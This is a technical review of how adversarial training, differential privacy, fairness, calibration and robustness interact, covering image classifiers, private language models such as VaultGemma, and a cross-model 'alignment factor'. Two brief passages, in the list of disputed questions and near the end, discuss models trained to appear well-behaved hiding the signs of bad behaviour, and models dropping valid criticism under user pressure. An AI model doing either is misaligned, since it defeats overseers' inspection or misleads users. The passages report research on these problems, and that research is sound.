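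The fairness training also lowered the network's accuracy from 84.4% to 78.0%, and a less informative prediction is harder to turn back into a record. Duddu and colleagues reply that the fair network's accuracy was similar for all three numbers of attributes, so accuracy can't explain the pattern. The ceiling makes this argument less convincing. Also, the attacker reconstructed records that weren't in the model's training data, so the experiment tests what a prediction reveals about the person it describes, not how well the model protects the people it learned from.

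Earlier work in their survey suggests the opposite for that second kind of privacy. Fairness training made membership inference easier, apparently because the model memorised some minority records to treat the groups equally. Whether fairness helps or harms privacy therefore depends on the attack, and an overall verdict on "fairness and privacy" would hide this.

Duddu and colleagues tested one other prediction, that explanations reveal the make-up of the training data, and it also held up. Two successes are encouraging, but the team chose both cases because the experiments were easy to run. The framework is also consistent with most of the interactions in their survey, but this is weaker support because they drew the factors from the same literature. They say it can't predict that adversarial training and private training widen gaps between groups, because the factor these defences share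 with unfairness describes rare categories, not minority groups. They also acknowledge that the factors are correlated with side effects but may not cause them. To test causation, someone would have to change one factor while holding the others fixed and see whether the side effect changed.

### Four disputed questions

The six properties in this report form 15 pairs. The study by Hesse and colleagues covers three of them: robustness with calibration, robustness with class balance, and calibration with class balance. Since class balance is only a rough stand-in for fairness, just one pair has been tested directly on a large scale. Neither of the large image studies measured privacy or interpretability, and honesty doesn't apply to image classifiers because they make no statements. The claim that *most* properties are independent is therefore extrapolated from a few. Independence also can't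 hold for every pair, because the theorem about calibration within groups and equal error rates applies whatever the training method.

The three views disagree about four questions that further evidence could help to answer.

1. Does a conflict lie in the goal or in the method? A proof can show that it lies in the goal. Without one, the best test is to reach the same goal by a different method and see whether the harm remains, as PixMix did for calibration and the detection of irrelevant images.
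2. Do good properties share a cause? If they do, training a model on one of them alone should improve the others, even where the training data give no hint of them.
3. Do shared internals help or hurt? Two properties may depend on the same parts of a network. An adjustment to those parts might then improve both, or it might be impossible to adjust one property without disturbing the other.
4. Does training a model to behave well make it harder to inspect? Good behaviour might come with cleaner internals and more candid reasoning. But training that rewards a model for appearing to behave well might also remove the signs by which people detect bad behaviour, and leave the behaviour itself in place.

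## What adversarial training does to calibration, fairness and privacy

Adversarial training has no equally strong alternative, so its side effects are hard to separate from those of robustness itself. But researchers have varied the method enough to learn something about how it affects calibration, accuracy gaps between categories and the privacy of training data. The causes seem to differ across the three.

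### Calibration

Adversarial training tends to make a network less confident. The network trains on images that an attack has made as hard as possible to label, so it gets many of them wrong, and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Whether lower confidence improves calibration depends on how overconfident the network was before adversarial training. Suppose that an ordinary network is right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 92%, and that adversarial training lowers its accuracy to 72% and its confidence to 74%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 12 points to 2. If confidence had instead started at 81% and fallen by the same 18 points, to 63%, the gap would have grown from 1 point to 9.

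The best-known evidence that adversarial training can improve calibration comes from *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022), which compared 71 robust networks from a public leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same architectures. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks were less confident when they were wrong, and their average calibration error was 0.19, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary networks.

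The figure of 0.67 can't be the usual expected calibration error. An overconfident network that is right on 95% of images, as ordinary CIFAR-10 networks typically are, can have an average confidence at most 5 percentage points too high. Grabinski and colleagues' formula raises the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin to a power. A high power makes the bin with the largest gap dominate the score, which would explain the figure. A few very overconfident predictions could then determine the score. Some of the robust networks, but none of the ordinary ones, were also trained on extra data, which can itself improve calibration.

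Hesse and colleagues found a slight trend in the other direction. In 11 matched pairs of ImageNet classifiers, adversarial training raised the average calibration error from 0.0056 to 0.0068, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than one time in ten. The errors are small because the score combines the usual calibration error with a second one computed for each of the 1,000 categories, and most categories get a probability near zero for any given image. The effect sizes in the two studies are therefore not comparable.

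The choice of networks explains at least part of the disagreement. When Hesse and colleagues looked only at three older residual networks like those in the earlier study, adversarial training cut the usual calibration error from 0.27 to 0.09. Nine of their 11 pairs have newer designs, such as vision transformers. Newer networks are often well calibrated already, so a loss of confidence can leave them underconfident. This explanation fits the results, but Hesse and colleagues don't report whether the robust networks were over- or underconfident.

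Adversarial training also makes confidence more useful for spotting mistakes, but only under certain attacks. Grabinski and colleagues found that under a PGD attack, ordinary networks were more confident when wrong than when right, while robust networks' confidence still helped to distinguish correct predictions from mistakes. On clean images, and under an attack that makes random changes instead of following gradients, confidence was about equally useful in both kinds of network. The researchers suspect that robust networks overfit to the kind of attack used in training.

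Poor calibration is probably the easiest of adversarial training's possible drawbacks to remove, since neither study reports using temperature scaling. Changes to the architecture may also help. Grabinski and colleagues saw better-separated confidences in robust networks with an improved way of shrinking the image between layers, and in one network with learnable activation functions.

Calibration also affects how robustness is measured. If a network's raw scores are extreme enough, its probabilities barely respond to small changes in the input, so a gradient-based attack gets little signal. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that some forms of adversarial training produce this effect, and that the apparent robustness of overconfident models dropped sharply once the attacker rescaled their scores with a fitted temperature. Simple rescaling worked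 less well on underconfident models. A tester who doesn't rescale the scores may credit a method with robustness that it doesn't provide.

### Accuracy gaps between categories

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) broke down the errors of a CIFAR-10 classifier by category. The ordinary network misclassified every image under attack, so the last column also shows how much adversarial training helped.

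| Category | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on cats by 23.5 points and raised accuracy under attack by 17.3 points. For cars, clean accuracy fell by only 4.3 points and accuracy under attack rose by 65.7. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each category, so a shortage of cat images can't explain the difference. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found such gaps across datasets, architectures and training settings, and attributed them partly to categories that share similar features.

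Xu and colleagues prove that the goal of adversarial training can produce a gap of this kind. They consider two classes whose examples scatter around different centres, one more widely than the other. In a version with a single feature, the compact class has centre −2 and standard deviation 1, the spread-out class has centre +2 and standard deviation 2, and an attacker can move any example by 1. The classifier picks a boundary and assigns everything to the left of it to the compact class. The boundary that gives the fewest errors is at −0.34 on clean examples and at +0.24 under attack.

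| Error | Boundary at −0.34 | Boundary at +0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Compact class, clean | 5% | 1% |
| Spread-out class, clean | 12% | 19% |
| Compact class, under attack | 25% | 11% |
| Spread-out class, under attack | 25% | 35% |
| Average, under attack | 25% | 23% |

The attack pushes the classes towards each other, so they overlap more. In the overlap, the compact class has more examples per unit of distance, so the boundary that minimises total errors gives that class more of the space. The harder class is worse off even under attack. The gap between the classes grows from 7 points to 18 while the average clean error rises by less than 2 points, so lower overall accuracy can't explain the wider gap.

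Any other method that minimised the average error under attack would produce the same boundary. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on real images with randomised smoothing, which makes it less likely that the harm is specific to adversarial training. But a developer doesn't have to minimise the average. In the example, a boundary at −0.33 makes the errors under attack equal, at 25%, and lowers average robustness by about 2 points.

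To reduce the gap in real networks, Xu and colleagues split the error under attack into the clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of images the network gets right until someone attacks them. During training, they regularly measure both errors for each category on held-out images. If a category's clean error is more than 5 points above average, they give its clean images more weight. If its boundary error is too high, they can give that error more weight, train on larger changes to the category's images, or both. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, where the baseline differs slightly from the earlier figures.

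| Training | Average clean error | Worst category, clean | Average error under attack | Worst category, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| With adjusted weights | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| With larger changes for weak categories | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| With both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

With both adjustments, the gap between the worst category and the average under attack shrank from 26 points to 17, while average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On photographs of house numbers, the same combination lowered all four errors, including the average clean error, which fell from 9.4% to 7.7%. Standard adversarial training had therefore not reached the best possible trade-off on that dataset, and part of the unfairness could be avoided without increasing any of the four errors.

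Later methods target the problem more precisely. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) adjusts the strength of the attack for each category and reports accuracy on the worst category 5 to 10 points higher than with earlier remedies. *DAFA* (2024) adds that a hard category gains more from shifting its boundary with similar categories than with distant ones, presumably because a network confuses cats with dogs far more often than with ships. The problem is still open. *GF-Score* (2026) lists several remedies from 2025 and 2026 and proposes a way to audit trained classifiers for gaps between categories without retraining or attacking them.

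On ImageNet the effect looks smaller. Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered class balance from 0.80 to 0.78 while accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Some of the decline in class balance may reflect the lower accuracy, since more accurate classifiers tend to be more balanced. But the class balance score also improves when a network becomes less confident about everything, so it may understate the damage. Self-supervised pre-training raised class balance slightly, but it can't replace adversarial training. The robustness it seemed to add under weaker attacks vanished under AutoAttack, where networks with and without it both scored 0.07.

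None of these experiments compares groups of people. Xu and colleagues worry that a robust face-recognition system might protect some ethnic groups less than others, which is plausible if one group's images lie closer to the decision boundary. But their proof is about the classes a classifier tells apart, while group fairness usually concerns people who belong in the same class, such as men and women who would repay a loan. Only a test on such groups can show how far the result applies to them.

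### Membership inference

Adversarial training can also make it easier to find out whose data a network learned from. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) used two simple attacks. One classifies an image as training data if the network gives its correct label a very high probability. The other applies the same test after altering the image with PGD. The table gives the accuracy of the better attack, where 50% is chance.

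| Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 55.9% | 68.8% |
| Pictures of clothing | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 57.4% | 75.7% |
| Movement data from smartphones | 55.4% | 60.1% |

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label across a small neighbourhood of each training image, but the network may not learn to do this for new images. On CIFAR-10, one such network's accuracy under attack was 96% on training images and 47% on new ones. If the network withstands an attack on an image, that image was therefore probably in the training set.

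The leak grew with the size of the neighbourhood and with the share of training images that Song and colleagues altered. When the training attack could change each pixel by up to 2, 4 or 8 steps out of 255, membership inference was right 67%, 72% and 76% of the time, respectively. When they removed individual images and retrained, the robust network's confidence on those images changed more than the ordinary network's, which is direct evidence that single records had more influence on the robust network.

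The categories on which adversarial training works worst also seem to leak the most. The confidence attack on the robust CIFAR-10 network was right 90% of the time for cats and 64% for cars. Song and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the ordinary network, so adversarial training may not have caused all of the difference.

### When the leak shrinks

The leak disappears if the network can't fit its training data closely. Song and colleagues also tested methods that train a network on a provable upper limit of its loss under attack. On the clothing pictures, these networks misclassified at least 10% of their own training images, and membership inference was right at most 53% of the time, less than for the ordinary network. On the faces, which the networks could fit, one of these methods raised the accuracy of membership inference to 76%.

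A more useful result comes from a penalty that makes the network's raw scores for clean and altered images more alike. This is what it did on the clothing pictures:

| Training | Clean accuracy on new images | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, new images | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 57.1% |
| Adversarial | 90.9% | 96.9% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
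| Adversarial, with the penalty | 87.0% | 81.6% | 78.7% | 51.5% |

The last network is the most robust of the three on new images and leaks the least. Robustness therefore doesn't have to reduce privacy, though here it came with a loss of 5 points of clean accuracy. On the faces, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 78% to 89% and cut membership inference from 69% to 63%, which is still above the ordinary network's 56%. Song and colleagues left open whether the conflict is fundamental, because all six defences they studied in detail could increase the leak.

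Hayes (2020) shows in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* that the answer depends on the amount of data and the strength of the attack. In his model, each feature varies around +μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier learns from n examples, and in the robust version an attacker can move every feature by ε. Hayes calculates how much higher the loss is on new examples than on training examples, because membership inference exploits that gap. Dividing the robust classifier's gap by the ordinary one's gives

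e^(−n(ε² + 2εμ)/2σ²) + e^(−n(ε² − 2εμ)/2σ²) − 1.

If μ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the ratio of the robust classifier's gap to the ordinary one's is 0.99 with one example, so the two leak about equally. Both gaps shrink as examples are added, but the ordinary classifier's shrinks much faster, and with ten examples the ratio is about 42. If ε = 2μ, the ratio is below 1 for any number of examples, so the robust classifier always has the smaller gap. That case has little practical value, because an attacker that strong can turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other.

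Experiments on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. With only 200 to 500 training images, robust networks resisted membership inference better than ordinary ones. As Hayes added images, both kinds leaked less, but leakage fell more slowly in the robust networks. More data therefore helps protect the people in it, but it doesn't remove the extra risk from adversarial training.

If overfitting causes most of the privacy leakage, as *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) argues, the usual remedies for overfitting should reduce it. They do in ordinary networks. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) finds that stopping training early makes membership inference attacks less successful. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), stronger data augmentation cut the share of training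 examples that a powerful attack identified from 8.5% to 0.8%, while accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.3%. These experiments don't include adversarially trained networks, which have a much larger gap between training and test performance.

But less overfitting doesn't guarantee privacy for everyone. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* that even networks that generalise well can leak information about a small subset of their training data. According to *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022), label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence, can narrow the gap between training and test accuracy and still make the network leak more. Song and colleagues measured the average accuracy of fairly simple attacks, as did Hayes, and that average is a poor guide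 to the risk for the most exposed people.

Developers can also train on synthetic images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures. The extra images should help a network stay robust on photographs it hasn't seen, and so reduce the leak. But Duddu and colleagues note that diffusion models sometimes reproduce training images exactly. If the diffusion model was trained on the same private photographs, the classifier could end up being trained on copies of them.

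### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use several methods to train networks with the same architecture and real training data until they matched in clean accuracy and in accuracy under AutoAttack on new images. It would then test whether the harm differed between methods.

A test of calibration should compare networks after temperature scaling. For privacy, the test should compare training methods that produce different gaps between robustness on training images and robustness on new ones. If networks with a larger gap leak more about their training data when robustness on new images is held fixed, overfitting is the likely cause. The privacy test should also use an attack that finds the most exposed records.

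Fairness needs a different comparison, because the proof shows that minimising average error under attack can hurt the harder class. Developers would have to train one set of networks for the worst category and another for the average, then measure how much less robust the first set is on average. They would also have to use data about people and measure each group's error rate with and without an attack.

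## What private training does to fairness, calibration and robustness

Separating the side effects of DP-SGD from those of privacy itself is as hard as separating the side effects of adversarial training from those of robustness. But differential privacy has an exact definition, so we can check whether the guarantee itself requires a given harm.

### How clipping and noise hurt small groups

Suppose a batch holds 98 examples from a large group and 2 from a small one. The network already does fairly well on the large group, so each example from that group has a gradient of length 3, while each example from the small group has a gradient of length 12. For simplicity, suppose also that gradients within a group all point in the same direction, and that the two groups' directions are at right angles.

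1. Without privacy, the large group pushes with a total strength of 98 × 3 = 294 and the small group with 2 × 12 = 24. The large group's push is about 12 times as strong.
2. Clipping every gradient to a length of C = 1 reduces the totals to 98 and 2, so the large group's push is now 49 times as strong.
3. If σ = 4, the large group's push is about 25 times the size of the added noise, but the small group's is only half of it. In about 31% of such batches, the noise moves the weights the wrong way for the small group.

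Over many batches the noise partly cancels, so it grows only with the square root of the number of batches, while the pushes grow in proportion to that number. Even so, the small group would need about 2,400 batches to stand out from the noise as clearly as the large group does after one, and every batch uses up some of the privacy budget.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) were the first to demonstrate this effect in neural networks, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. In one experiment, they trained a network on handwritten digits after removing all but 500 of the 5,851 eights. At the start of ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the eights and less than 3 for the other digits.

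| Training | Accuracy on eights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise (ε ≈ 6.2) | 77% |

Accuracy on the digit 2, which kept all its images, fell only from 99% to 98%. With clipping alone, the average gradient for the eights shrank from 116 to below 20 as the network learned them. With clipping and noise, that gradient was still 110 after 60 passes through the data, so clipping removed more than 99% of it.

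A privately trained network that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training images, and one that classified tweets by sentiment lost more on African-American English. Group size was not the only factor, since a privately trained network still recognised reptiles well from relatively few photographs. Later studies found larger accuracy losses for a majority group when its data were more complex.

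### Whether the fairness cost belongs to privacy

As in Feldman's argument, the limit that privacy sets loosens to a factor of e^(kε) for k similar records, and for 500 eights at ε ≈ 6.2 that factor is too large to have any effect. The definition of privacy therefore allows a private network to learn the eights, and it forces lower accuracy only on people with very few similar records in the data. The proof that exact fairness and pure privacy conflict doesn't cover DP-SGD.

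Mangold, Perrot and colleagues proved in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) that, for some simple models, the loss of fairness from private training must shrink as the dataset grows. Their proof uses a model's margin on an example, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score.

1. If the weights move by a distance d, the margin changes by at most L × d, where L depends on the example. A prediction can flip only if its margin is smaller than that.
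2. The accuracy on any group therefore changes by at most d times the group's average of L/|margin|.
3. The noise needed for privacy moves the weights by a distance roughly proportional to √p/(nε), where p is the number of weights and n the number of training records.
4. The usual fairness gaps are built from such accuracies, so doubling the data roughly halves the most that privacy can change them.

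For ε = 1, the bound on how much private training can change equal opportunity was 10.4 percentage points with 182,339 records about celebrity photographs and 0.17 points with 1.5 million census records. In the private models that Mangold and colleagues trained, equal opportunity changed by less than the bound.

These were logistic regressions with at most about 40 weights. The proof requires a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks lack. It also assumes that gradients never exceed a fixed limit, so it accounts for the noise but not the distortion from clipping. Even if the same formula held for Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit network, which has 431,000 weights, √p would be about 100 times as large, so the developer would need about 100 times as much data for the same bound.

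A similar calculation shows that a group's absolute size matters, rather than its share of the data. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) uses the rule of thumb that ε is about B√T/(σN) for T batches of B examples from N records. A group with m records supplies mB/N examples to the average batch. With C = 1, its total push after T batches is at most mBT/N, while the total noise across all p weights is about σ√(Tp). The ratio of push to noise is therefore at most about mε/√p. In the digit experiment, this ratio is at most about 0.5 for the 500 eights and 6 for a digit with 6,000 images (computed directly from the settings, since the rule of thumb is loose there).

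Berrada and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also produced the strongest evidence that the harm from private training is avoidable. They trained a large network on public photographs, then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD at ε = 8 on hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays. They measured AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. On one collection of X-rays, the private network scored 89.2% and the non-private network 90.0%. On another, they scored 79.5% and 81.1%, and the private network's gaps between groups defined by age, sex and race were on average no larger. With privacy, the largest gap was somewhat bigger for race and sex, and smaller for age and type of insurance.

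The X-ray study used batches of 4,096 images. In their earlier work, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried few settings and trained on wildlife photographs in batches of 32 because their graphics card ran out of memory with larger ones.

Berrada and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 without any pre-training. The private network reached 81% accuracy, compared with 93% for the ordinary one, and its accuracy varied more between categories. When they stopped ordinary training early, at about 80%, the gaps between categories were similar to the private network's. DP-SGD is therefore no more unfair than other training that reaches the same accuracy, at least with balanced data. People in the worst-served group are still worse off with private training, though, because without privacy nobody would have stopped at 80%.

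The harm returned when a class had few training examples. When only about 500 of the training images showed cats, the private network never predicted "cat", although its overall accuracy was about 75%. When equally few showed cars, ordinary networks did much better on cars than private networks with the same overall accuracy.

Better tuning alone doesn't reliably solve the problem. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (*Private and Fair Machine Learning*, 2025) trained small networks on six datasets at ε = 5. When they reused the best settings for ordinary training, private training widened the accuracy gap on four of the six. Searching for the best settings for private training narrowed the gap on two of those four and removed it on one. The search also leaks some private information unless the developer makes it private too.

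When models predicted income, private training widened the gap between groups in accuracy but not in AUC. Berrada and colleagues' X-ray results are all in AUC, so they don't rule out larger gaps in error rates once a hospital sets a cut-off for diagnosis.

Demelius and colleagues also tested DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a variant that scales all gradients by a common factor instead of shortening only the long ones. In the example above, the pushes would become 24.5 and 2. The small group regains its original share of the total, but its push is no stronger relative to the noise. This may be why the variant gave mixed results. With tuned settings, it narrowed the accuracy gap on two of the six datasets.

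The privacy guarantee itself therefore seems to cause the problem only for people with a handful of counterparts in the data. For groups of a few hundred, the cause is mostly DP-SGD. For groups of many thousands, it is mostly weak training, which public pre-training and large batches can largely make up for. Recent theory supports the first part of this. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) shows that, in two-layer networks, DP-SGD raises errors most on atypical examples. But Xu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, warns that public pre-training may not help if the public and private data have very different features. Pre-training on everyday photographs did help with X-rays, so a developer can't tell from the subject of the pictures alone whether it will help.

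### Why private classifiers are overconfident

Clipping can also ruin calibration. Suppose that 100 training examples look identical to a network, with 80 labeled A and 20 labeled B. Let p be the network's confidence in A. With the usual loss, each A example pushes p up with strength 1 − p, and each B example pushes it down with strength p. Ordinary training settles where 80(1 − p) = 20p, so p = 0.8 and the network is perfectly calibrated.

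If every push is clipped at 0.1, the B examples can pull back with a total strength of only 2, so training settles where 80(1 − p) = 2, or p = 0.975. The network is still right 80% of the time but is now 97.5% confident. This happens because confident mistakes produce the largest gradients, and clipping removes most of their effect.

*On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021) reports such overconfidence and proposes global clipping, which also scales gradients by a common factor and would leave p at 0.8 in the example. In *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) measured the problem on seven tasks with pre-trained networks at ε = 8. The table shows the expected calibration error on four of these tasks.

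| Task | Ordinary | Private | Private, temperature scaling | Private, Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of food | 0.035 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.070 | 0.166 | 0.085 | 0.049 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 0.028 | 0.149 | 0.092 | 0.031 |

The private network in the last row was right 85% of the time. With complete confidence in every answer, it would have had a calibration error of 0.150. Its actual error was close to that, so it had nearly complete confidence in almost all its answers.

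Zhang and colleagues traced most of the miscalibration to clipping. When they added noise without clipping, the calibration error fell sharply. They also stopped ordinary training early to match the private networks' accuracy, and the ordinary networks were still much better calibrated. Lower accuracy therefore doesn't explain the miscalibration, although it did explain the gaps between categories on CIFAR-10.

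To repair calibration, the developer sets aside 10% of the training data, trains the network privately on the rest, and then uses DP-SGD on the reserved part to fit either temperature scaling or Platt scaling, a slightly more flexible adjustment of the scores. Since no record is in both parts, the overall privacy guarantee stays the same. Calibration error fell by a factor of 3.1 on average, and accuracy dropped by at most about one percentage point. Global clipping helped on images but made almost no difference on text.

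Temperature scaling doesn't repair all the damage to calibration. On a set of sentences designed to make shortcuts fail, it reduced the private network's calibration error only from 0.48 to 0.35. It also applies the same correction to everybody, so it doesn't ensure calibration within each group. Zhang and colleagues did not rescale the ordinary networks, whose calibration would probably have improved too.

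### Noise that certifies robustness

The mathematics of differential privacy can also guarantee robustness, if we treat an image as the dataset and a small change to its pixels as the changed record. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) introduced this method under the name PixelDP. It works as follows, leaving out δ for simplicity:

1. Add a layer of random noise to the network, strong enough that no allowed change to the image can alter the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε.
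2. Run the network on the image many times with fresh noise, and average the score of each label.
3. An attacker can then lower the average score of the leading label by a factor of at most e^ε, and raise any other by at most the same factor.
4. If the leading label would still win in that worst case, no allowed change can alter the answer.

With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. If the two highest scores are 0.80 and 0.15, an attacker can at most lower the first to 0.49 and raise the second to 0.25, so the answer stays the same. If they are 0.60 and 0.30, the worst case is 0.36 and 0.49, so the method can't certify the answer. The certificate holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, apart from a small chance of error in estimating the averages.

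The noise that PixelDP adds to predictions does not protect the privacy of the people in the training data. DP-SGD does protect them, by adding noise during training, but it offers no guarantee about altered images. A developer who wants both guarantees has to combine the two methods, as *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) does.

### Why private networks look both more and less robust

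Without such a certificate, researchers have to attack privately trained networks to see how robust they are, and the results conflict. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) tried a broad range of attacks and found private networks less robust than ordinary ones. This fits Xu's theory that noise in training leaves the network with poorly learned features that are easier to attack.

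*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu, 2022) found the opposite on CIFAR-10. With public pre-training and ε = 2, a private network had 69% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 steps out of 255, 16 percentage points more than its non-private counterpart. Bu attributes the difference from earlier work to settings, pre-training and the choice of private optimiser.

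The non-private network in that comparison must have scored about 53% under attack, although it had no robustness training either. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually misclassify almost every image under a strong attack, so either the pre-training provided much of the robustness or the attack was mild. The result doesn't show that private training can replace adversarial training.

Private networks may be less robust than they appear. Boenisch and colleagues found that badly chosen DP-SGD settings can cause gradient masking, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines as a network's gradients not being useful for finding harmful changes. Attacks like PGD then miss harmful changes that still exist. The overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues measured is one likely cause, as overconfidence was in some adversarially trained networks. A fair comparison should therefore rescale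 the private network's scores first and include attacks that don't use gradients.

### Private language models

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. It was pre-trained entirely with DP-SGD, at ε = 2, on the same mixture of data as the ordinary Gemma 2 models. This differs from teaching a chatbot not to reveal private information. *VaultGemma* (2025), the developers' report, acknowledges that private models are still less useful than ordinary ones.

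Part of that gap is in truthfulness. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and had another model check each claim against Wikipedia. The table gives the average share of correct claims.

| Topics | VaultGemma (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B, from 2019) |
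|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and models | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
| Science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Random older articles | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which is older than the articles. None of the ordinary models is an exact match for VaultGemma, since Gemma 2 is twice its size and Gemma 3 belongs to a later family.

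Fine-tuning gives a cleaner comparison. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 newer Wikipedia articles. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning raised it only to 33.8% at ε = 16 and lowered it to 31.6% at ε = 8. Human checkers also found more errors in the private model's articles. Private fine-tuning did not harm what the model had learned in ordinary pre-training. It therefore seems to stop a model from learning new facts, leading the model to make false statements instead.

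Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary places, to see how often a fact must recur before the model learns it. At ε = 13 or below, the model failed to learn even the facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. This threshold probably doesn't apply to large models, because the dataset had only 30 facts, and the noise is very large compared with the signal in a dataset that small. VaultGemma learned a good deal at a much stricter ε.

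These failures of truthfulness don't show that private models are less honest. Ramesh and colleagues did not train the models to admit ignorance. Such training might turn some of the false statements into "I don't know".

Private fine-tuning also made GPT-J less certain of the next word, whereas private classifiers are too certain of their answers. A toy model that counts how often one word follows another suggests how this can produce falsehoods. Noise in the counts gives some probability to pairs that never occurred in training, and the more noise Ramesh and colleagues added, the more false statements the toy model produced. But a model that has learned less should be less certain, so the flatter probabilities don't show that private language models are badly calibrated. Showing that would require comparing their confidence with how often they are right.

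*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared VaultGemma with the same two Gemma models. One test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a sentence with a stereotype than to a paired sentence without one, so 50% is neutral. VaultGemma scored 58%, Gemma 3 63% and Gemma 2 64%. On sentences that link occupations to "he" or "she", the figures were 50%, 59% and 62%. The results for free writing were mixed.

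Tenorio and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD weakens the memorised associations behind stereotypes. But VaultGemma was also slightly worse at telling sensible sentences from irrelevant ones. Gemma 2 was best at this and showed the strongest preference for stereotypes. Private training may therefore have reduced stereotyping simply by making the model weaker. Earlier work that Tenorio and colleagues cite found that private fine-tuning made stereotypes worse.

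A preference for stereotypes is also a different problem from the accuracy gaps that DP-SGD caused in classifiers. Tenorio and colleagues looked for such gaps in predictions of income, reoffending and credit risk, but all three models did little better than chance on most of these tasks. A model that guesses treats every group alike, so these tests can't show whether private pre-training makes models less accurate for small groups than for others.

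## Whether language models that are safe in one respect are safe in others

The comparisons with VaultGemma involved only a few models at a time. As with image classifiers, safety properties that share a cause should be positively correlated across a much larger collection of models. Researchers who looked for such correlations among language models in 2026 got very different results.

### A general factor in 24 models

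*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 kinds of behaviour, using 904 scenarios in which good behaviour has some downside. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator, and the model fails if it drops its criticism because of this claim. The model Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation from 1 to 5. Across the 24 models, 95% of the correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54.

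To see how much of this a single trait could account for, Petrova and Burden used principal component analysis. The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each behaviour, and rescales the columns so that they all vary equally. It then finds the weighted sum of the columns that differs most from model to model. This sum is the first component, and the method gives the share of the table's total variation that it explains. If k behaviours all have the same positive correlation r with each other, the share is

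(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The share of variance explained by the first component must be compared with chance, because it is 50% even for two unrelated behaviours. For 37 behaviours with a correlation of 0.54 between each pair, it would be 55%. Petrova and Burden found 60.2%, while the second component explained only 7.8%. With random scores, the first component would rarely explain more than about 14%. Petrova and Burden conclude that there is a general alignment factor, comparable to the general factor in human intelligence tests.

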